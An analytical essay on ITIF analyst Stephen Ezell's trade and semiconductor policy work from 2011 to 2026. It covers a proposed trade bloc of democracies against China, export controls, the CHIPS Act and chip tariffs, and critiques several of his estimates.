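In July 2026, ITIF declared the era of free-trade globalization over. The slogan came from Atkinson's *The Era of Global Free Trade Is Over* (2026), which ITIF published in January. In May, *Strategic Techno-Economic Agreements* (Ezell and Balbontin, 2026), written with ITIF associate director Rodrigo Balbontin, turned the idea into a proposal for the Hinrich Foundation, which publishes research on trade. The full version, *Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 6* (Balbontin and Ezell, 2026), appeared on 27 July and lists Balbontin first. It opens a little more cautiously than the slogan: the era "should be over, but autarky should not replace it".

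They propose binding agreements among democracies, with 15 components. Seven would strengthen the members' own industries and eight would constrain China's. A full member would get zero tariffs on goods made mainly within the bloc, ideally on all products but at least on those that matter for defence and advanced industry. In return it would have to accept all the other components, which include these:

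- aligning its export controls and its screening of Chinese investment with those of the other members;
- abolishing taxes aimed at large digital companies;
- excluding Chinese advanced-technology companies from public contracts unless no alternative exists;
- imposing on Chinese companies the same restrictions that China imposes on foreign ones;
- obtaining the other members' consent before making binding agreements with China.

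Australia, New Zealand and South Korea already have trade agreements with China and might have to renegotiate them. Countries that accepted most of the terms could become "cooperating partners" without full access to members' markets. An "observing" status would suit poorer countries that do not want to choose a side. The "NATO for trade" is again a core feature.

Allies might not gain enough to justify joining. By Balbontin and Ezell's figures, the average American tariff was only 2 to 3 percent before April 2025, so the main reward would largely restore access that allies had until recently, and in exchange they would have to confront one of their biggest customers. The two accept that perhaps only "a few brave nations" would join at first. They also say the United States must earn allies' trust by no longer treating them as it treats China, and criticise a government investigation of excess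 manufacturing capacity that covered both China and allies. In March, ITIF had cited what seems to be the same investigation without objecting.

Much of this fits what Ezell had said before. GTIPA's creed is that prosperity depends on countries keeping the rules, and he had argued for 15 years that China does not. The proposal still aims for free trade among countries that keep them. To this extent, he has applied an old principle to worse circumstances and given up hope that China will change. In 2022 he still called full Chinese compliance the preferred outcome, but in 2026 he and Balbontin called the hope of negotiating market-based rules with China a fiction.

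But the purpose of trade policy has changed too. In 2011 Ezell objected to policies that merely move innovation from one country to another. The July paper describes a zero-sum contest and makes weakening China's industries an aim in itself. It also classifies industries by a different standard, how much leverage an enemy would gain by cutting off supplies. Semiconductors, drugs and machine tools meet this standard. In 2022 Ezell had listed wind turbines among the advanced technologies China was trying to dominate, but the July paper groups them with furniture and toys as goods the United States could manage without.

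Balbontin and Ezell are also inconsistent about when the contest would end. They write in one passage that global free trade must wait at least until China becomes a democracy, and in another that China could stop the new arrangement by ending its unfair practices, though they are sure it never will. Only the second condition follows from the principle that countries should trade freely if they keep the rules. The first changes that principle, because it would exclude China even if it kept every rule but remained a one-party state. It is harder to say how far this change is Ezell's own, since he shares the paper with Balbontin and its central idea with Atkinson.

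## How semiconductors became a focus, 2019 to 2026

Ezell began writing about semiconductors regularly in 2020, when Congress was considering subsidies for chip factories and the Trump administration was restricting sales to Chinese companies. Much of this work relies on the idea that chip companies fund research from their sales, so lost sales slow innovation. He uses it to support action against Chinese subsidies and to oppose broad American export controls, which forbid selling certain goods abroad or require a licence to do so.

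### Earlier work on chip tariffs

Ezell had written about chips before, as a trade issue. In ITIF's *Boosting Exports, Jobs, and Economic Growth by Expanding the ITA* (2012), he argued for widening the tariff-cutting Information Technology Agreement (ITA). Its product list had not grown since 1996 and left out some memory chips and a newer class of chips that combine several components. Ezell estimated that a wider agreement would raise American technology exports by $2.8 billion and support about 60,000 jobs.

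Governments agreed on a plan to expand the pact in July 2015. SEMI (2015), a trade association for the chip industry's suppliers, credited the agreement to years of effort by technology companies. Ezell's paper was a small part of that effort. He repeated its argument, that cheap chips benefit the industries that use them, when he opposed American chip tariffs in 2025.

### Export controls and allies, 2019 and 2020

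The Export Control Reform Act of August 2018 prompted Ezell's 2019 report on export controls, which he wrote with research assistant Caleb Foote. The act required the Commerce Department to control "emerging and foundational" technologies essential to national security, but left the department to decide which ones qualified. By May 2019 the department was considering a list that ranged from biotechnology to robotics and AI. Ezell urged "extreme caution" in the announcement of the report (ITIF, 2019).

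ITIF's *How Stringent Export Controls on Emerging Technologies Would Harm the U.S. Economy* estimated that such controls could reduce exports by $14.1 billion to $56.3 billion over five years and put 18,000 to 74,000 jobs at risk. The low figures assume that exports from the affected industries, about $282 billion over the five years, fall by 5 percent, and the high figures assume 20 percent. The range shows the possible losses under controls of different strictness, but not how strict the controls were likely to be.

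Semiconductors were only part of this. ITIF (2019), citing Bloomberg's coverage, said the chip industry could lose more than 9,000 jobs after a year, apparently in the 20 percent case. Ezell and Foote wanted controls only on products that gave a specific and identifiable military advantage.

In June 2020 Ezell called for semiconductor legislation in The Hill, a Washington newspaper. In August the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell Huawei any chip designed or made with American equipment or software. On 17 September ITIF published his paper *An Allied Approach to Semiconductor Leadership*. The reason he gave for his interest was that chips had become too expensive and complex for any country to make alone. The number of companies making the most advanced chips had fallen from almost 30 to five in twenty years. The timing suggests that the Huawei rule also added to his interest.

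He therefore wanted the countries that could make chips, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands, to agree on export controls. If the United States alone forbids a sale, a foreign competitor may make the sale instead. The American company then loses the revenue and China still gets the technology. Ezell credits this proposal to a phone call in July 2020 with Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official who had overseen export controls. He suggested that the United States raise it at an international conference on sensitive technologies that September.

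### How sales pay for research

Foote had linked sales to research in 2019, when he said that export controls reduce the profits companies can reinvest. Ezell developed this argument in ITIF's *Moore's Law Under Attack* (2021). Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, a pace that is expensive to maintain. Designing a chip at the 5-nanometre level, then the most advanced in production, cost almost $550 million, and a factory to make such chips cost about $20 billion. After that, each additional chip costs little to make. Each generation leads for only two to four years, so a company needs large sales to recover its costs and finance the next one.

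A simple example shows how Ezell uses this. Suppose a Chinese customer wants to buy $1 billion of chips. In 2018, by ITIF's figures, American chip companies spent 17.4 percent of their sales on R&D, and Chinese ones spent 8.4 percent. If research rises and falls in proportion to sales, the purchase has these effects:

| What happens to the $1 billion sale | American research | Chinese research | Total |
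|---|---|---|---|
| An American company makes it | $174 million | $0 | $174 million |
| A subsidised Chinese company takes it | $0 | $84 million | $84 million |
| Washington forbids it and a Chinese company fills the order | $0 | $84 million | $84 million |
| Washington forbids it and nobody else can fill the order | $0 | $0 | $0 |

American research falls by the same amount whether the company loses its customer because of a Chinese subsidy or an American export control. Ezell can therefore oppose the subsidies and still want the controls kept narrow. Total research falls most when nobody else can supply the product, but that is also the only case in which the control keeps the product out of China. The argument suits chip makers, several of which fund ITIF, because it supports both protecting them from subsidised rivals and letting them sell to China.

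The weak point is the assumption that research spending moves in proportion to sales. Ezell supports it with a correlation between a company's revenue in one year and its research spending in the next. He gives the correlation as 0.93 in one place and 0.89 in another, where 1 would be a perfect match. The lower figure covers Intel, Micron, SK Hynix and TSMC from 2010 to 2019. Revenue and research spending both tend to rise as a company grows, so the correlation could be high even if losing one customer had little effect on research. A company might also protect its research budget by paying shareholders less.

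The example also depends on Chinese companies spending a smaller share of their sales on research than American companies do. That share had already risen from 6.3 percent in 2012 to 8.4 percent in 2018. If it reached the American rate, a sale that moved to China would reduce American research but not the world's total.

### The patent estimate

Ezell's best-known figure from 2021 is his estimate that Chinese innovation mercantilism led to about 5,100 fewer US semiconductor patents in 2019, a year in which about 19,500 were issued. The calculation covers only 2019, although he writes in his introduction that the loss is more than 5,000 patents "annually".

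He found that non-Chinese companies obtained four times as many patents as Chinese companies for the same amount of sales. He then assumed that, without unfair policies, Chinese companies would have had a third of their actual market share and non-Chinese companies would have made the remaining sales.

These assumptions do not seem to produce his result. By ITIF's count, Chinese companies had about 7 percent of the industry's revenue in 2019. Taking away two-thirds of that would move less than 5 percent of the world's chip sales to companies that patent more. With 19,500 patents in all, the gain would be roughly 700. For the gain to be 5,100, Chinese companies would have needed nearly 40 percent of the market. Unless Ezell used a step that his explanation omits, the estimate is about seven times too large.

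The assumed market share is also a guess. Ezell points out that Chinese chip makers were well behind technically and received large subsidies, so they would probably have sold less without state help. But that doesn't show that they would have lost exactly two-thirds of their sales.

### The CHIPS and Science Act

In the 2021 report, Ezell also urged the new Congress to fund a programme to support American chip making, which Congress had approved at the end of 2020 but not yet funded. The money he sought included $10 billion to match state and local incentives for factories and $7 billion for research. He also supported a 40 percent tax credit for investment in equipment and buildings, and wanted the government to at least triple its own spending on semiconductor research, which was $1.7 billion in 2019.

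The resulting CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $52.7 billion, including $39 billion for manufacturing and $11 billion for R&D, as well as a 25 percent tax credit. The original bills had sponsors from both parties, so it is hard to say what difference Ezell made.

The Act also raised a question that his definition of mercantilism had left open: whether a country can subsidise factories without doing what it accuses China of. In 2021 Ezell accepted tax incentives as fair if companies from every country could use them. The CHIPS programme largely meets that condition. By August 2024 it had announced $8.5 billion for Intel, $6.6 billion for Taiwan's TSMC and $6.5 billion for South Korea's Samsung. Ezell also objects to the scale of Chinese support. From 2014 to 2018, subsidies equalled just over 40 percent of revenue at SMIC, China's leading contract chip maker, and at most 3 percent at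 TSMC, Intel and Samsung.

But the United States hoped to double its share of world chip production, and any gain in share must come from other countries. Ezell defended the original grants as a way to match what other governments offered. However, in his own history of the industry, he wrote that about half of the decline in America's share came before China greatly expanded its chip policies. He attributed much of the overall decline to companies moving production abroad and to the success of TSMC's business model. The Act may still be good policy, but it does more than undo damage from mercantilism.

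Ezell especially liked the tax credit because a company that built a factory could count on receiving it, while an application for a grant might be rejected. He wanted Congress to extend the credit through 2030 and open it to companies that only design chips. The credit has since risen to 35 percent but is due to expire at the end of 2026.

### How far behind China was in 2024

Ezell's next major report came out of a grant that the Smith Richardson Foundation gave ITIF to examine how innovative Chinese industries were. He wrote the study of chips, *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (August 2024), using company case studies, interviews with specialists, and data on patents and scientific articles.

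Ezell concluded that China was about five years behind in high-volume production of the most advanced logic chips, which process data. Intel's chief executive had put the gap at ten years that January. China was further behind in chipmaking equipment, but industry analysts put the design of Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone only 18 to 24 months behind its rivals. China had aimed to supply 70 percent of its own chips by 2025 but seemed likely to reach only 30 percent.

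Ezell's five-year estimate is for August 2024. He thought China was catching up rapidly in many areas, so the estimate isn't a reliable measure of the gap in 2026. Dan Hutcheson of the research firm TechInsights told The Atlantic that Chinese companies were still two generations behind, as they had been a decade earlier, which suggests a steady gap.

In 2019 Ezell wanted export controls only on products that gave a specific military advantage. In 2024 he recognised that controls might also serve to slow a competitor's industry more generally. He recommended either strict controls on a few products or a focus on "chokepoint technologies" such as chip-making equipment, which China cannot easily replace. He still opposed controls that the United States imposed alone. He rejected the claim that American controls had caused China to build its own chip industry, since China began that effort years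 earlier, but he accepted that the controls had made it more urgent.

He did not say in his recommendations whether advanced AI chips should be among the few controlled products. His 2020 principle was that American companies should be free to sell goods no better than those available from foreign competitors. Applied to AI chips, it would allow sales of chips that Chinese companies can match and leave room for controls on better ones. This is an inference, and he did not take this position himself.

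### What the evidence says about controls

Ezell argues that export controls reduce sales and that lower sales reduce research. He has better evidence for the first claim. In 2024 he cited a study by Matteo Crosignani and colleagues, which found that American companies subject to export controls lost Chinese customers, including some the controls did not target, and did not replace them elsewhere.

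The second step is less certain. A study of 30 chip companies by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, found no substantial evidence that the controls had harmed innovation. This counts against the idea that any loss of Chinese sales soon visibly damages research, but growing demand elsewhere could have hidden a smaller or slower effect. The industry's worldwide revenue rose from $412 billion in 2019 to about $792 billion in 2025, so a company could lose customers in China and still have more to spend on research than before.

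Much stricter controls could have a larger effect. In November 2025, ITIF analyst Trelysa Long estimated that completely cutting American chip makers off from China would cost them $77 billion in sales and reduce their R&D by about 24 percent. Her report, ITIF (2025), does not contradict the CSIS study, because it models a far more drastic break than the existing controls. It does not confirm Ezell's argument either, because its model assumes that lost revenue reduces research, which is the claim in question.

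Even if the link is strong, lost research has to be weighed against the purpose of a security control, which is to deny a technology to a rival. The sales argument omits this benefit. Flynn (2020) warned in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* of substantial security risks if democracies lost their lead in AI. A government might reasonably give up the $174 million of research in the example above to delay a rival's military technology by several years.

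People on the security side have also recognised that export controls can harm innovation. CSIS's *Comments to the Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* called the existing controls too weak and rooted in the Cold War, but asked whether blocking a given transfer would do more harm than good to America's technological capabilities. Ezell asks much the same question. The two sides disagree mainly about how to weigh hard-to-measure military risks against commercial losses that companies can estimate.

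### Tariffs and the memory shortage

In 2025 the Trump administration investigated chip imports under Section 232, a law that allows tariffs on national security grounds. ITIF (2025) filed comments on 7 May. Two weeks later it published *Short-Circuited* (2025), which Ezell wrote with Long and Meghan Ostertag. They estimated that a 25 percent tariff on all imported chips would cost American households $122 in the first year and a cumulative $4,208 by the tenth.

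Long and Ostertag, with help from Ezell, updated the estimate in June 2026 in ITIF's *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports*. They start from an average tariff of 2.4 percent, so a 25 percent tariff raises prices by 22.6 percent. They assume purchases then fall by 26 percent, or $12.5 billion. This reduces the country's stock of computers and similar equipment by 3.2 percent, which lowers economic growth by 0.19 percent in the first year. They put the ten-year loss at $1.6 trillion.

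The ten-year figure is less reliable. The model values the equipment stock at $396 billion and assumes it loses 22.8 percent of its value a year, about $90 billion. But the published figures imply that only chip imports, worth $48.1 billion in 2025, replace what wears out. The stock would therefore shrink by more than 10 percent in the first year even without a tariff, and any given fall in imports would be larger relative to the remaining stock.

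The basic objection to the tariff, which doesn't depend on that model, is that the United States makes less than one in eight of the world's chips, so data centres, carmakers and other buyers would have to pay more for imports until new factories opened. Ezell used the same reasoning in 2011 against India's tariffs on computers. But in 2024 he suggested that rich countries consider restricting imports of heavily subsidised Chinese chips.

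In January 2026 the administration imposed a 25 percent tariff on a narrow group of advanced computing chips. By September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was planning a broad tariff with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*.

By then, a shortage was raising the price of memory chips. CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* explains that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron were prioritising the specialised memory that AI data centres use, which left less of the ordinary kind for phones, laptops and cars. New factories were still several years away. Ezell wrote about the shortage in an ITIF paper in October 2026. The next month, Williams's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2026) described American companies weighing their immediate need for Chinese memory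 chips against the longer-term risks.

In 2021 Ezell had feared a glut, quoting warnings that China's state-backed memory makers would flood the market and drive out better companies, as had happened with solar panels. During a shortage, Micron can sell all the chips it makes, so a Chinese chip in an American laptop may not take a sale from it, and Ezell's argument about lost research has less force. The argument would matter again if Chinese companies used the shortage to win customers and build factories, then kept producing after demand fell.
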